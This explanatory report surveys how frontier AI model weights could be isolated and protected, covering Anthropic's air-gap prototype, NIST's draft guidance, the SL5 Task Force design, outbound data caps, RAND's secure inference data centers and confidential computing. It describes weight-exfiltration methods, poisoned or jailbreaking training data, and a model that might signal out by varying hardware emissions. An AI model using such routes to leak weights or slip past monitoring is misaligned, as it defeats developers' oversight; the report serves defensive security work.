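Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July 8, separates what the company plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It recommends security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" for models that could replace the rare experts needed to develop new chemical or biological weapons, and for models that could automate, or dramatically speed up, the work of large teams of top researchers in fields such as AI and weapons development.

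Anthropic says it can't commit to following these recommendations on its own. For the weapons models, it plans to apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more kinds of use. For the research models, it plans to log and monitor all critical development work and to complete research projects on extreme security. RAND's fully isolated research network is part of SL5, so even the industry-wide recommendation doesn't include one.

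Anthropic argues that the danger to society depends on every developer. If a careful company stopped to build defenses while others continued, the least careful would set the pace of development. This argument has some merit when applied to theft. A spy who can take an equally capable model from a poorly defended rival gains little from attacking Anthropic, so society gains less from Anthropic's spending on security. The argument is weaker if Anthropic has the most capable model, because no rival has a substitute to steal. Anthropic has made further commitments that apply only when it is confident that other relevant developers are also following the recommendations.

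### The air-gap prototype

In February 2026, Anthropic set a goal of starting "moonshot" security projects by April (original wording in Anthropic's *Previous goals*, 2026). One candidate was a "mock secure research environment", a very small simulation of how its staff would work under extreme security. It would include isolated networks, physical protection and "green lines" for limited remote connections. If those lines carried data automatically, the environment wouldn't be air-gapped under the CNSS definition.

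Another candidate was a study of using confidential computing throughout a model's development. In April, Anthropic chose the mock environment and a method for verifying that a model's answers come from a particular set of weights. The verification method could reveal that someone had altered or swapped a model but wouldn't stop anyone from copying one.

On May 5, Anthropic postponed the first phase of the mock environment from May 15 to September 30 to move the staff to general security improvements. It also said early discussions had left it "skeptical that isolated networks are a feasible path forward" within one to two years, which would mean no isolated network before roughly May 2027 to May 2028. But Anthropic thinks its systems could plausibly automate the work of top research teams as early as the start of 2027, so isolated networks could arrive after the models that most need them.

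The roadmap's October 19 update is more encouraging. By then, Anthropic had built prototype environments, run real workloads in them to measure the lost productivity, and studied which systems would take longest to change for "air-gapped operations". It had also listed the controls it would need and begun putting them into production. The roadmap doesn't give the size of the productivity loss, which is the figure other companies would most want to know.

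Anthropic did little work on the prototype's physical controls because it prioritized other projects. The prototype can therefore test how well researchers work with restricted connections, but not whether a spy could enter the building and copy the weights.

The company also plans to move inference systems into isolated environments "in the near future", but it gives no date and doesn't define "isolated". If the systems serve paying customers, the term may mean logical isolation. Anthropic is also setting goals for the physical security of data centers as it builds more of its own. Its broader program of security improvements has a target date of July 2027.

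### Outside checks and estimates

The table lists the main arrangements described so far, along with OpenAI's model at Los Alamos for comparison.

| What is isolated | From what | Who reports it | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's computing clusters | Outside networks, by a default block on outbound traffic | Anthropic, August 2026 | Anthropic mentions none |
| Anthropic's weights | Employees who lack a second person's approval | Anthropic, May 2025 | Outside auditors reviewed the initial design of the ASL-3 controls |
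| Copies of Claude at hosting partners | Other systems, by logical separation | Anthropic, May 2025 | Anthropic requires penetration tests but gives no results |
| Anthropic's prototype environments | Outside networks, with limited remote connections in the original plan | Anthropic, October 2026 | Anthropic mentions none |
| OpenAI's o3 at Los Alamos | The wider internet | Vox; the laboratory says only that the network is classified | A government laboratory runs the system |

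The arrangement in the table that is closest to an air gap is at a government laboratory, and it protects one copy of a model that OpenAI also sold commercially.

Outside auditors suggested important improvements to Anthropic's first ASL-3 design. The company also hires penetration testers to attack its systems and find weaknesses. It holds several security certifications common among technology companies, including SOC 2 and ISO 27001. These certifications show that outsiders have examined its general security practices, but they aren't good evidence about how it isolates its weights.

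*Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), published by the Foundation for American Innovation, an American think tank, explains why. It compared widely used standards, including those two, with the needs of data centers that train frontier models, and found that the standards weren't designed for this purpose. For example, they don't adequately cover access to checkpoints, the portable copies of a model that a developer saves during training so that it can resume after a fault. The foundation thinks the standards work well in ordinary data centers and recommends adding to them. Until that happens, AI companies have to invent some of their own controls, and auditors have no agreed standard for judging them.

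Anthropic also publishes risk reports on its models, and the February 2026 edition included a section on weight security. The newsletter writer thezvi (2026) notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust could have asked for an outside review of the August edition but hadn't. Anthropic's policy calls for at least one outside reviewer once its models can automate or greatly accelerate AI research. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, is expected to review the 2026 security incidents, but those incidents involve agents attacking other systems, not theft of weights.

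In May 2025, Thiergart informally estimated that most leading companies were between SL2 and SL3, and thought that a few of the most advanced might be starting on SL4. She expected companies to confine weights to data centers, but said that researchers sometimes still kept them on their own hardware and laptops. An air gap around a data center would not protect those copies.

The estimate is well over a year old. It predates Anthropic's 2026 work and any changes other companies have made since, so it is better evidence of the industry's starting point than of any company's current practices.

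### What official guidance asks for

Anthropic's scaling policy is voluntary, and the company covers its legal duties, such as those under California's SB 53, in separate documents. NIST is preparing guidance on AI data centers in response to a federal plan that calls for new technical standards for high-security sites. It published the first public draft, *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (SP 800-239; Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), in July and took comments until September 25. Private companies don't have to follow the guidance, and it doesn't require an air gap.

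Guo and Tomlinson build on NIST's earlier work on scientific supercomputers and divide an AI data center into four zones, for computing, storage, management and outside access. A gateway in the access zone passes customers' requests to the machines that run the model. Other machines bring in training data and send data out. The basic design therefore includes a connection to the outside.

For some high-security sites, they suggest limiting how fast data passes through the gateways in either direction, similar to Anthropic's bandwidth limits. They mention physical air-gapping once, as something that data centers sometimes need to keep training data untainted and legally compliant, rather than to protect the weights from theft.

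Guo and Tomlinson's main recommendations would suit a connected site. They recommend that operators log requests and answers, because someone may be trying to copy a model's abilities by collecting its output. They also want operators to check every user, device and program each time it asks for access, rather than trust whatever is already inside the network. Their other recommendations are confidential computing, and human approval before critical steps such as releasing a model.

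The draft covers only the computing environment and leaves buildings, staff and supply chains, on which an air gap also depends, to a related project. It is also a first analysis, on which NIST intends to base later guidelines. For both reasons, it should not be read as a judgment against air gaps. According to the draft, AI data centers currently lack established security standards of their own.

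Some of the threats Guo and Tomlinson describe would matter even to a company that wanted an air gap. Most servers in these data centers contain a small extra computer, the baseboard management controller, which lets administrators monitor and restart the machine remotely. It runs independently of the server's operating system and uses a separate management network. Guo and Tomlinson cite flaws that could give an attacker full remote access to a controller and, from there, a way into the server. A company could disconnect every ordinary network cable and still have no air gap if the management network connected to the outside.

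Training a model across several data centers creates a similar problem. Developers do this when one site can't supply enough power or cooling, and Microsoft has linked sites with dedicated optical fiber to make it possible. The linked sites could in principle form one large air-gapped network, but the fiber may run for hundreds of miles outside the company's property. Guo and Tomlinson warn that attackers could intercept the traffic on such links.

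## What would an air-gapped AI laboratory look like?

No AI company claims to run an air-gapped laboratory, but the SL5 Task Force has published a draft design for one. The group started in March 2025 and belongs to the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a US nonprofit. Lisa Thiergart and IST's chief executive, Philip Reiner, lead the task force and wrote the draft with Yoav Tzfati, Peter Wagstaff, Luis Cosio and a specialist in machine security who goes only by "Guy".

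The draft is version 0.1, dated March 2026 and posted as a preprint in May. It consists of additions to SP 800-53, NIST's large catalog of security measures. Thiergart and colleagues list 43 measures, far fewer than the 262 in RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026), even though SL5 is much stricter than SL3. The draft is short because it covers only what a company must plan years ahead, mainly buildings, chips and staff, and leaves most ordinary high-security measures to later versions.

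Thiergart and colleagues want AI companies to have the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to be able to activate it within six months of deciding to use it. Since accreditation alone typically takes 12 to 18 months for a government SCIF, six months is realistic only if the company has already built the rooms, bought the chips and vetted the staff. Even 2028 may be too late. On its web page, *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, the group says that on the current path SL5 will probably not arrive before AI systems can automate AI research, which is when it thinks companies will need SL5 most.

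The design is meant to withstand attackers in RAND's OC5 category, which is comparable to 1,000 experts with up to $1 billion. If spread over four years, that budget would be $250,000 per person per year, which wouldn't leave much after salaries. The attacker's bigger advantage is probably the infrastructure and access that the state behind it already has. The company decides which of its models are capable enough to need this protection. The design also covers research that would help a rival build a similar model, and the data that goes into and comes out of the protected models.

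The authors thank security staff from several AI companies, including Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, and Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer. They also thank Rob Joyce, a former cybersecurity director at the National Security Agency. They caution that these people don't necessarily endorse everything in the draft, and being thanked doesn't commit their employers to building anything.

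### A network inside a network

The outer layer of the design, the SL5 Network, has no connection to any outside network. The company develops, trains and internally uses its protected models there. The network may include several data centers and offices, joined by encrypted links. The design probably allows this because, as Thiergart noted in 2025, top engineers don't want to move to a data center in the desert.

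The SL5 Network contains weight enclaves, smaller networks that hold the protected weights and every system that reads them. Hardware limits how fast data can leave an enclave, as RAND also recommends. Anything too large to send under that limit has to travel on encrypted drives or other physical media.

| | SL5 Network outside the enclaves | Weight enclave |
|---|---|---|
| Location | Several sites, including offices | One facility |
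| Main work | Writing code, running experiments, using less sensitive models | Training, inference and other work that reads protected weights |
| Code it can run | Some unreviewed code, in confined environments | Only code that the company has tested and signed |
| Network connections | Encrypted links between sites, none to outside networks | A rate-limited connection to the rest of the SL5 Network, none directly to other enclaves |

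Programs elsewhere in the SL5 Network can send requests to a model in an enclave and get answers back automatically. Under the CNSS definition, that means there is no air gap between the two layers, although Thiergart and colleagues call the enclaves "air-gapped subnetworks". An intruder who got into the outer layer would have trouble copying the company's best model but might be able to send it requests.

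### One experiment, from idea to result

Suppose a researcher in San Francisco wants to know whether a model's internal activity reveals that it is about to give a false answer. This is a question in mechanistic interpretability, the study of the calculations inside a model. The steps below follow the draft's rules, but the experiment and its figures are invented.

A researcher leaves her phone outside and goes through two interlocking doors into a shielded room, where a second authorized person must be present the whole time. At her terminal, she asks the company's best model how to test an idea. Her request travels over an encrypted link to an enclave in a data center in another state. The model reasons at length, but only a short plan comes back. One proposal is to remove the model's written reasoning inside the enclave to save bandwidth.

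A less capable model in the outer network turns the plan into code. Nobody has to review this code first, as long as it runs in a confined environment with few privileges. The researcher tries it on a small model that doesn't need SL5 protection, finds two bugs and fixes them within an hour. Up to this point, she can work almost as quickly as she could at an ordinary company, if the software libraries she needs are already inside.

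She then wants to repeat the test on the best model, so she has to run her program in the enclave. The design doesn't allow interactive coding there, so she can't adjust the program as it runs. She submits the finished version for testing, and the company signs it digitally, because the enclave's chips run only code with a valid signature. If the company counts the test as an operation on the weights, two people must also approve it, including at least one specially vetted weight custodian. If she finds a third bug, she has to fix it outside the enclave and submit the program again.

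The program runs the model on 1,000 questions and records its internal activity at one token in each answer. If the model has 100 layers, or stages of calculation, and each produces 10,000 numbers of two bytes, each recording takes up 2 MB and the full set 2 GB. The draft gives no figure for the cap, but in 2024 RAND suggested 5% of the weights per year. At that rate, an enclave with a 2 TB model could release about 274 MB a day, so the recordings alone would use up the whole enclave's allowance for more than a week.

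Her program therefore analyzes the recordings inside the enclave and sends out a table of a few kilobytes. If the table gives her an idea for a different analysis, she needs another signed program. How much this slows her down depends mostly on how long testing and signing take. An hour's delay would be a nuisance, but a week's delay would change which experiments she tried. The authors don't give an expected time.

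### One batch of training data

The company also needs data from outside. It might, for example, want to train a model on ten million scientific papers from the web. Staff first put the papers in a staging area that is physically separate from the internal systems, and software there screens them for material that could harm a model. The papers may contain poisoned examples, which teach a model hidden behavior during training, or jailbreaks, which are written to make a model ignore its rules. The software also has to check images, code and any other format a model might take as input.

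Papers that pass can go inside. If the software flags a paper, can't process it or can't reach a clear result, the paper goes into quarantine for human review. The draft's overview seems to require human review of all outside data, but the detailed rules require it only for quarantined data. If the software wrongly flags one paper in 100, reviewers will still have 100,000 papers to check. At three minutes each, this would take 5,000 hours, or about two and a half years for one full-time reviewer. The rules let a company review only a sample, but it then has to decide what to do with the unread papers.

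Any poisoned paper that the software misses enters the laboratory without further checks. Because detection is still unreliable, the authors want companies to fund research on better detectors and to record which version of the software screened each batch. The company could then rescan old batches with a better detector. If it found a poisoned paper after training, it would know which models to distrust, though it might have to retrain them.

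The proposal doesn't specify how approved papers get from the staging area to the internal systems. If each paper contains 100 KB of text, all ten million would fit on a 1 TB drive, which someone could carry across without breaking the air gap. A cable that transferred each paper automatically after screening would be more convenient, but the SL5 Network would no longer be air-gapped, even if the cable ran through a data diode.

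### Rooms, staff and chips

Everyone who uses the SL5 Network would have to work in a "Red Zone", a room that meets an adapted version of the government's rules for SCIFs. The company's own security chief or site security manager would accredit the room. The authors ask whether this self-certification gives meaningful assurance, since a security chief may be pressured to approve a room that the company has already paid for.

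The rules ban wireless devices, cameras, microphones and video calls in Red Zones. Mint's *AI national security threat* reports that US authorities arrested an OpenAI engineer in October 2026 and accused him of hiding an audio recorder behind a television in an executive conference room. The rules also require racks in the weight enclaves to have shielding that cuts the power of radio signals by a factor of ten billion, partly because an advanced model might be able to send messages by varying its hardware's emissions.

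The paper sorts staff into five sensitivity levels. Every employee fills in a private version of the long background form that the US government uses for security clearances. People at the top two levels also have interviews, and the company screens those at the top level again every 13 months. The top level is for weight custodians, but only people at this level can enter a Red Zone without an escort. Staff can access the SL5 Network only from Red Zones, so a company would have to vet nearly all its researchers as strictly as its weight custodians or provide many escorts. With 300 researchers at lower levels and one escort for every five, it would need 60 escorts.

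A private company can't vet people as thoroughly as a government can, and the authors say it may need the government's help to stop an attacker of this kind. They are also unsure how to screen people who aren't US citizens to an equivalent standard, and how closely an employer can monitor staff under California and Illinois law. Thiergart says ordinary government clearances take too long for the AI industry, where a very high proportion of technical staff aren't US citizens. She adds that dividing up information as strictly as secret government programs do would make research prohibitively slow. *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 2026) argues that the security of leading AI companies should be a national security responsibility rather than a private business decision.

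The chips that run the models also need features that current products lack. The design assumes that an attacker may control the server an AI chip is plugged into, so the chip must be able to block the server from reading its memory and must check for itself that its code has a valid signature. Thiergart and colleagues say that NVIDIA's Blackwell chips rely on a protected part of the server's main processor for both jobs, and that commercial chip makers don't design against physical attacks.

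Another gap is what the authors call composition attacks. An attacker who controls the server may be able to leak the weights gradually by running permitted operations in a particular order, even though each operation is harmless alone. The chip could check the order of the operations, or the company could combine them into larger programs that it has tested as a whole. Nobody yet knows whether either method is practical for the full range of work in an enclave. Chip makers need years to add security features, so companies that want them by 2028 have to ask early.

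### Can a network that spans cities be air-gapped?

The name "air-gapped" is questionable because encrypted links connect the laboratory's sites. Each link must pass through at least two encryption devices in series, from different manufacturers. Someone who tapped the fiber would record only encrypted data, and an attacker who found a flaw in one device would still have to defeat the other.

Whether the network is air-gapped depends partly on what the fiber is connected to. If a dedicated fiber joins only the company's own sites, those sites can still form one large air-gapped network. If the traffic passes through a telecommunications company's shared equipment, the outermost encryption device is physically connected to an outside network and exchanges data with it automatically, so the SL5 Network would fail both conditions of the CNSS definition. Thiergart and colleagues don't specify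 which kind of link a company should use.

People could still reasonably call such a laboratory air-gapped. The outside equipment carries the traffic without being able to read it, and nobody on the internet can connect to the machines behind the encryption devices unless the devices fail. Governments also extend their classified networks between sites over encrypted links, and people commonly call those networks air-gapped.

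A shared line gives an attacker opportunities that a true air gap doesn't. The attacker can probe the outermost encryption device at any hour without entering a building. Malware already inside the network might also leak a key by varying the timing of its messages, which someone watching the line can measure without decrypting anything. "Closed encrypted network" would be a more accurate term than "air-gapped" for a network that uses shared lines.

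The authors question whether anyone can adequately protect a long-distance connection against the most capable states, even with several approved encryption devices in a row. They also suggest that devices certified by the National Security Agency may be preferable to the commercial ones they specify, but a company would need the government's cooperation to get the certified devices.

The draft's rules for enclaves are even harder to apply over long distances. Traffic from an enclave must travel through a hardened or alarmed conduit whenever it leaves a Red Zone, even if it is encrypted. Such a conduit is feasible between neighboring buildings but hardly between San Francisco and a data center several hundred miles away. The draft doesn't explain how the rule applies to a model's answer on its way to a distant office.

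### Training across several sites

The biggest constraint on an AI company may be that weight enclaves can't connect directly to each other. When developers train one model at several sites, each site works through part of the training data and calculates a gradient, a list of the changes that would improve the weights. The sites then combine their gradients, update the weights and start the next step. A gradient has one number for each weight, so the gradient for a 2 TB model is also about 2 TB.

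At RAND's 5% a year, sending one 2 TB gradient under the enclave's cap would take 20 years. Couriers could carry it on encrypted drives instead, and Thiergart and colleagues offer one speculative example in which the sites exchange gradients this way once a day. Moving 2 TB a day averages a respectable 185 Mbit/s, but the sites would have to wait a day between exchanges. If they normally updated the weights together every 30 seconds, using couriers would reduce the number of joint updates from 2,880 a day to one.

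The sites could keep training separately between exchanges, but their copies of the model would diverge. The authors' example uses reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. This may suit infrequent exchanges better because each site can spend much of the day generating attempts, though the authors give no evidence that it would work. They concede that training across distant sites may be infeasible under their rules. A company could avoid the problem by training each model at one very large site, if it could get enough power there.

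They list this among their main open questions and ask for ideas. They may relax the rule if long-distance connections turn out to be safe enough. Otherwise, a company that adopts SL5 will need to choose its sites years before it knows how large its future models will be.

### Later versions and criticism

In *About the SL5 Task Force and this standard* (2026), Thiergart and colleagues date their latest update June 4 but still call the draft version 0.1. The update keeps the rule that each enclave must be in a single facility. The SL5 Task Force's *open questions* still include how low to set the cap on outbound data, and whether an enclave needs its own building or only its own room or rack. These details could change the design's cost considerably. A separate rack can go in an existing data center, but a separate building needs its own land, power and cooling.

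There is little published criticism of the draft. In January 2026, before it came out, jesse__ argued in a discussion of the group's approach on the programmers' forum Hacker News that locking up weights was futile because attackers could still exploit a model by sending it requests. Another user, luiscosio, apparently the co-author Luis Cosio, replied that some of the work was moving away from assuming unrestricted access forever, and that the group was prototyping very low-bandwidth gateways. The objection has some force for a model that answers the public, since rivals can learn from its answers, but much less for a model in the SL5 Network, which takes no requests from outside.

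Another possible objection is that companies won't want to build the design. Several Anthropic employees are acknowledged for helping with the draft, but the company expressed doubts about isolated networks in May 2026, which suggests that even Anthropic would find it difficult to have the option by 2028.

A facility that only runs finished models may be easier to build. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) describes SL5 facilities of this kind, with data diodes and fixed software. RAND thinks companies could build them now with proven technology, and recommends them for national security and emergency response. But the researcher in San Francisco couldn't do her experiment in one, because the software is fixed and she needs to run a new program every time she has an idea.

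## Can an isolated model still serve users?

A model behind an air gap can answer people who work behind the same gap, as o3 does for scientists at Los Alamos, but it can't hold a live conversation with anyone outside. A customer's question has to reach the machines that hold the weights, and the answer has to come back within seconds. That takes a connection that carries data automatically in both directions, which the CNSS definition rules out. A single data diode doesn't help, because it carries data in only one direction and would block either the question or the answer.

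A courier could carry questions in and answers out on a drive without breaking the air gap. This would work for translating an archive of documents overnight. But if the courier made one round trip a day, a conversation of ten questions, each depending on the previous answer, would take ten days.

Serving the public also exposes the weights in more places. *CloakLM* (2026), which proposes disguising how weights are laid out in a chip's memory, describes inference as running in many locations, on rented chips and in shared data centers. The same weights serve millions of requests, so a thief who copies a little at a time can eventually get the complete model.

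Developers have three partial solutions: a cap on outbound data, a special-purpose data center that RAND has proposed, and confidential computing. All three can let a model answer users live, so none is a true air gap.

### Capping the data that leaves

An outbound cap limits how much data can leave the systems that hold the weights. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) explains that if only 10 GB leaves a data center, nobody can have stolen more than 10 GB, whatever method they used. For a 1 TB model, that is 1% of the weights. Thiergart and colleagues propose putting such a cap around each weight enclave, and Anthropic already limits outbound bandwidth on its connected network.

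The time needed to copy the weights is the file size divided by the cap. A 1 TB file contains 8 × 10¹² bits, so under a 1 Mbit/s cap, copying it takes 8 million seconds, or about 93 days.

The lowest cap a company can set depends on how much text its users need. A model picks each token from a fixed vocabulary, and 17 bits can identify any token in a vocabulary of up to 131,072 (2¹⁷) entries. At 17 bits per token, a public service that produces 1 million tokens per second across all its customers needs 17 Mbit/s, and a company whose own staff use 10,000 tokens per second needs 0.17 Mbit/s. The last row of the table uses the limit RAND suggested in 2024, 5% of the weights per year.

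| Use | Tokens per second | Cap | Time to copy 1 TB | Time if the thief compresses the weights to a quarter of the size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large public service | 1,000,000 | 17 Mbit/s | 5.4 days | 1.4 days |
| Small public service | 59,000 | 1 Mbit/s | 93 days | 23 days |
| Internal use | 10,000 | 0.17 Mbit/s | 545 days | 136 days |
| RAND's suggested limit | 750 | 0.013 Mbit/s | 20 years | 5 years |

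A cap on its own therefore does little to protect a large public service, since a thief could finish copying the weights within a week. It helps much more when the model is only used internally, because the theft would take 545 days. By then the developer would probably have a better model, though the stolen one could still be dangerous. Compressing the weights weakens the protection considerably, because it cuts the time to 136 days, which many thieves would be willing to wait.

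RAND's suggested limit is much safer but allows only about 129,000 answers of 500 tokens per day. That would be enough for 3,000 employees who each ask about 40 questions a day, but 15 AI agents each writing 50 tokens per second all day would use the entire limit.

The table assumes that the thief uses the connection's whole capacity. This would leave no room for real answers, so customers would complain long before the copy was finished. A more careful thief might have malware send pieces of the weights as answers to a few customer accounts. At 1% of the large service's traffic, the copy would take 545 days. Good monitoring can therefore make even a loose cap useful by forcing the thief to go slowly. But Thiergart and colleagues treat the cap as the last line of defense, for cases where monitoring has failed and the thief can use much more than 1% of the traffic.

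Dividing a service among many sites doesn't necessarily help. Suppose a company replaces its large service with 100 sites, each capped at 0.17 Mbit/s. A thief who breaks into one site still needs 545 days to copy the weights, but one who breaks into all of them can take a different hundredth from each and finish in 5.4 days. If the sites run the same software, one flaw might let the thief into all of them.

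A cap works best for a very large model that produces only text, because it depends on the weights being much larger than the outputs people need. Thiergart and colleagues say a company needs other controls where this isn't true. Someone could copy out a 10 GB model in 5.4 days even at the internal-use cap. Images also use a lot of capacity, with a 1 MB image taking up as much as 470,000 tokens. At 0.17 Mbit/s, one such image would take 47 seconds to send and delay everyone else's answers.

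*Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* suggests two ways to tighten a cap without harming legitimate users. One is to compress the answers, since text generally compresses better than weights do. If compression reduced the average token from 17 bits to 3 (an invented figure), the large service would need only 3 Mbit/s, and copying the weights at that rate would take 31 days.

The other option is to have a less capable "gateway" model write the answers. It would send questions to the most capable model, which would reply in very few bits. Ten yes-or-no replies would take 10 bits, compared with 8,500 bits for a 500-token answer. With ten replies per answer, a service giving 2,000 answers per second would need only 20 kbit/s, and at that rate a thief would need almost 13 years to copy the weights. This could work well for checking the gateway model's drafts, but it would work badly when the customer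 is paying for something the gateway model can't write, such as a long and difficult program. The gateway's own weights would also be outside the cap and easier to steal.

### RAND's secure inference data center

RAND calls its August 2026 design for running finished models at SL5 a secure inference data center (SIDC). The design is meant to protect the weights, the algorithms, and users' questions and answers from theft and tampering.

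RAND's design divides the system into strictly separated partitions, so that someone who breaks into the part that receives questions doesn't automatically reach the part that holds the weights. It also uses data diodes, and RAND wants engineers to formally verify the rules for passing messages between partitions. This means specifying mathematically what a component may do, then proving that its design can't do anything else. For example, engineers might prove that an exit gate never passes a message of more than 2,000 tokens, whatever data reaches it.

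Such proofs are practical for a small circuit with one job, but much harder for an ordinary server, whose software may have many millions of lines. This is a good reason to insist, as RAND does, on minimal, purpose-built features. But a proof applies only to the design, so it wouldn't reveal that someone had altered a chip at the factory.

In a simple arrangement of these parts, a user types a question at an approved terminal. An intake machine checks that the question is plain text of a permitted length and sends it through an inward diode. The machines inside run the model and pass the answer to an exit gate. The gate checks the answer's format and length, then sends it through an outward diode to the terminal. The whole process could take seconds.

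Together, the two diodes let data travel both ways, so they wouldn't by themselves stop malware from hiding pieces of the weights in the answers. But no data can leave by the route the questions use, so everything has to go out through the exit gate, which can be simple enough to verify and could also cap the amount of outgoing data.

In *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers*, Comer and Young (2026) approach the same problem by starting with the losses they want to prevent, drawing up a generic design, and removing every step and feature they consider unnecessary. They chose fixed software, no networking, restricted physical inputs, very few people on site, and a service that tolerates delays and is available only intermittently. They think adding controls to a general-purpose system has "limited upside".

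"No networking" is closer to a true air gap than the limited connectivity in RAND's August report. It would rule out the quick answers in the example above if it covers the link with users.

RAND recommends SIDCs for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, but says that limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access make them less suitable for general use. A few hundred government analysts could probably manage with approved terminals and a model that rarely changes. Customers of a public service expect to upload files, search the web and connect the model to their own software, and each of these features adds a path for data. The developer also wants to improve the model and its safety filters often, but would have to repeat the checks before installing each change.

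Repairs would be awkward too. If 5% of a site's 10,000 chips failed each year, one or two would fail every day. The operator would have to keep letting technicians in or put up with a growing number of dead chips.

Emergency response is a slightly odd use to recommend if the service is intermittent, because a model that is offline when a flood begins would be more useful for planning than for the response itself. The recommendation makes more sense if emergency workers have a live connection and mainly need assurance that nobody has tampered with the answers.

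RAND says that operators can build SIDCs today with proven technologies, but it recommends detailed design and prototyping as the next step. The parts may be ready, but someone still has to show that they work together at a useful scale and price.

### Confidential computing

Confidential computing disrupts a commercial service least, because customers can keep using an ordinary internet connection. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by Anthropic and the AI security company Pattern Labs, describes how confidential computing could protect a developer's weights and a customer's data on a cloud company's machines.

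The weights stay encrypted in storage and on the way to the server, but the chips have to decrypt them to run the model. Cryptographers can calculate directly with encrypted numbers, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic say these methods aren't yet fast enough for AI inference. Ganji (2025), in *Application of Cryptographic Primitives in AI Accelerators*, is more optimistic and considers them computationally demanding but scalable.

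Confidential computing decrypts the weights only inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), a part of the hardware whose memory the rest of the machine, including the server's operating system, can't read. The hardware also turns off the debugging tools that programmers normally use to watch a program run.

A server might load a model as follows:

1. It copies the encrypted weights into the TEE.
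2. The hardware computes hashes of the software in the TEE and signs them with a secret key of its own. This signed record is called an attestation.
3. The TEE sends the attestation to a key-management system, along with a temporary public key.
4. The key-management system checks the signature and compares the hashes with those of the approved software.
5. If they match, it uses the temporary key to encrypt the key to the weights, so that only this TEE can read it.
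6. The TEE decrypts the weights and begins answering requests.

The customer can check the attestation too, then encrypt a question so that only the TEE can read it. The cloud company then can't see the weights, the question or the answer. Without this step, the weights are still protected, but the company can read the conversation.

Weights on an AI chip need extra protection because the chip is separate from the server's main processor. Some chips have their own trusted execution environment (TEE) and can receive the weights in encrypted form. For other chips, engineers can extend the main processor's TEE to cover the chip. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that this second method isn't fully secure, since data travels unencrypted between the processor and the chip.

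### What attestation doesn't prove

An attestation shows that genuine hardware is running the approved software, but a bug in that software could still let an attacker send the weights out through the same channel as the answers. Pattern Labs and Anthropic therefore recommend keeping the program small and letting all parties inspect its source code. Each party can also build the program separately and compare the results to check that the finished program matches the code they inspected.

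Old software versions are another danger. If a developer fixes a serious bug but the key-management system still accepts the old version, an attacker can run that version, pass the attestation check and use the bug to read the weights.

The scheme also depends on the hardware's signing key staying secret. Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (2026) describes a system from the company OPAQUE that releases the key to the weights only to hardware the developer has approved. According to the article, a signature is equally valid whether it comes from an authorized signing key or one that an attacker has extracted. OPAQUE says it has run the system on a real AI chip, but its 91 public tests use made-up evidence and skip the check on AI chips. Passing them shows that the program follows its rules but doesn't show that a particular machine is secure.

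The security of the weights also depends on where the developer keeps the key that decrypts them. In an example from Pattern Labs and Anthropic, an intruder who takes over a company's cloud administrator account could edit the rule about who may use the key, then decrypt a stolen copy of the weights without accessing a TEE. For SL4 and SL5, RAND wants the key created and stored inside the TEE.

For especially risky models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the key-management system offline until a server needs to load the weights. This gives some of the protection of an offline root key, because the key is easier to isolate than the service. According to NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*, attestation typically happens only once, when the server starts, so a few servers that run for months would rarely need the key, while a public service that starts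 new servers whenever demand rises would need it all the time.

Even the most advanced TEE setups depend on dozens of components, according to *AI Security Priorities*, and a flaw in any one can expose the weights. If each of 30 components independently had a 1% chance of containing an exploitable flaw, the chance of at least one such flaw would be 1 − 0.99³⁰, or about 26%. The figures are invented, but they show why a system made of many good components can still be weak. RAND's design tries to avoid this by using fewer, simpler components.

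### Physical attacks

A TEE is designed to withstand an attacker who controls all the software around it, but it gives much less protection against someone who can open the server. Pattern Labs and Anthropic list cold boot attacks, in which an intruder cuts the power and reads the memory chips before their contents fade. Ganji describes side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from signals such as power use, and fault attacks, which disturb a chip until it makes errors that reveal secrets. She warns that physical attacks remain possible even with encryption.

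RAND's conditions for SL4 and SL5 require a TEE that protects against physical attacks. Thiergart and colleagues say commercial chip makers don't design against such attacks. If so, current products don't meet these conditions by themselves, and a company would still need guards, locked racks and checks on new equipment. Guards at the data center also couldn't prevent someone from tampering with a chip before delivery.

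The chip makers' exclusion of physical attacks matters most when the server is on the customer's premises. NVIDIA proposes a way to run a closed model there while the developer keeps exclusive control of the weights. It would stop an administrator from copying the weights file, but the customer could still take the server apart in private.

### Speed and readiness

NVIDIA says its Blackwell chips run inference at up to 98% of normal speed with confidential computing turned on. This is the vendor's best result, and small jobs slow down more because encryption adds a fixed amount of time to each one. At 98%, a company that needs 10,000 chips would have to buy about 200 more.

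Help Net Security's *This supercomputer encrypts your data even while it's running it* (2026) reports independent measurements from the University of Cologne, in which the strongest protection slowed one genetics job by about 4.4% and another by 18%. The second job used memory heavily, and most of the encryption takes place in memory. These tests used ordinary processors rather than AI chips, so they don't contradict NVIDIA's figure, but they show that the slowdown depends heavily on the job.

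Companies can already buy this technology. NVIDIA's Blackwell systems support up to eight chips with encrypted links between them, and VentureBeat describes encryption across a whole rack in the newer Rubin generation. VentureBeat also cites a survey that found 18% of organizations using confidential computing in production and 57% testing it. The Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group with an interest in the technology, helped produce the survey. The survey covers many uses besides AI, so it is weak evidence of how many developers protect their best weights this way. Anthropic describes confidential inference as only one component of its effort to secure its models.

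### Comparing the three

| | Outbound cap | Secure inference data center | Confidential computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker it is meant to stop | Anyone copying weights over the network, including through unknown software flaws | The most capable states | Someone who controls the server's software, including the cloud company |
| Attacker who may still succeed | An insider with a drive, or a patient thief if the cap is loose | Someone who alters the hardware or corrupts trusted staff | Someone with physical access, a stolen signing key or a flaw in the approved software |
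| Users it suits | Staff who need text from a very large model | A small group with fixed needs | The general public |
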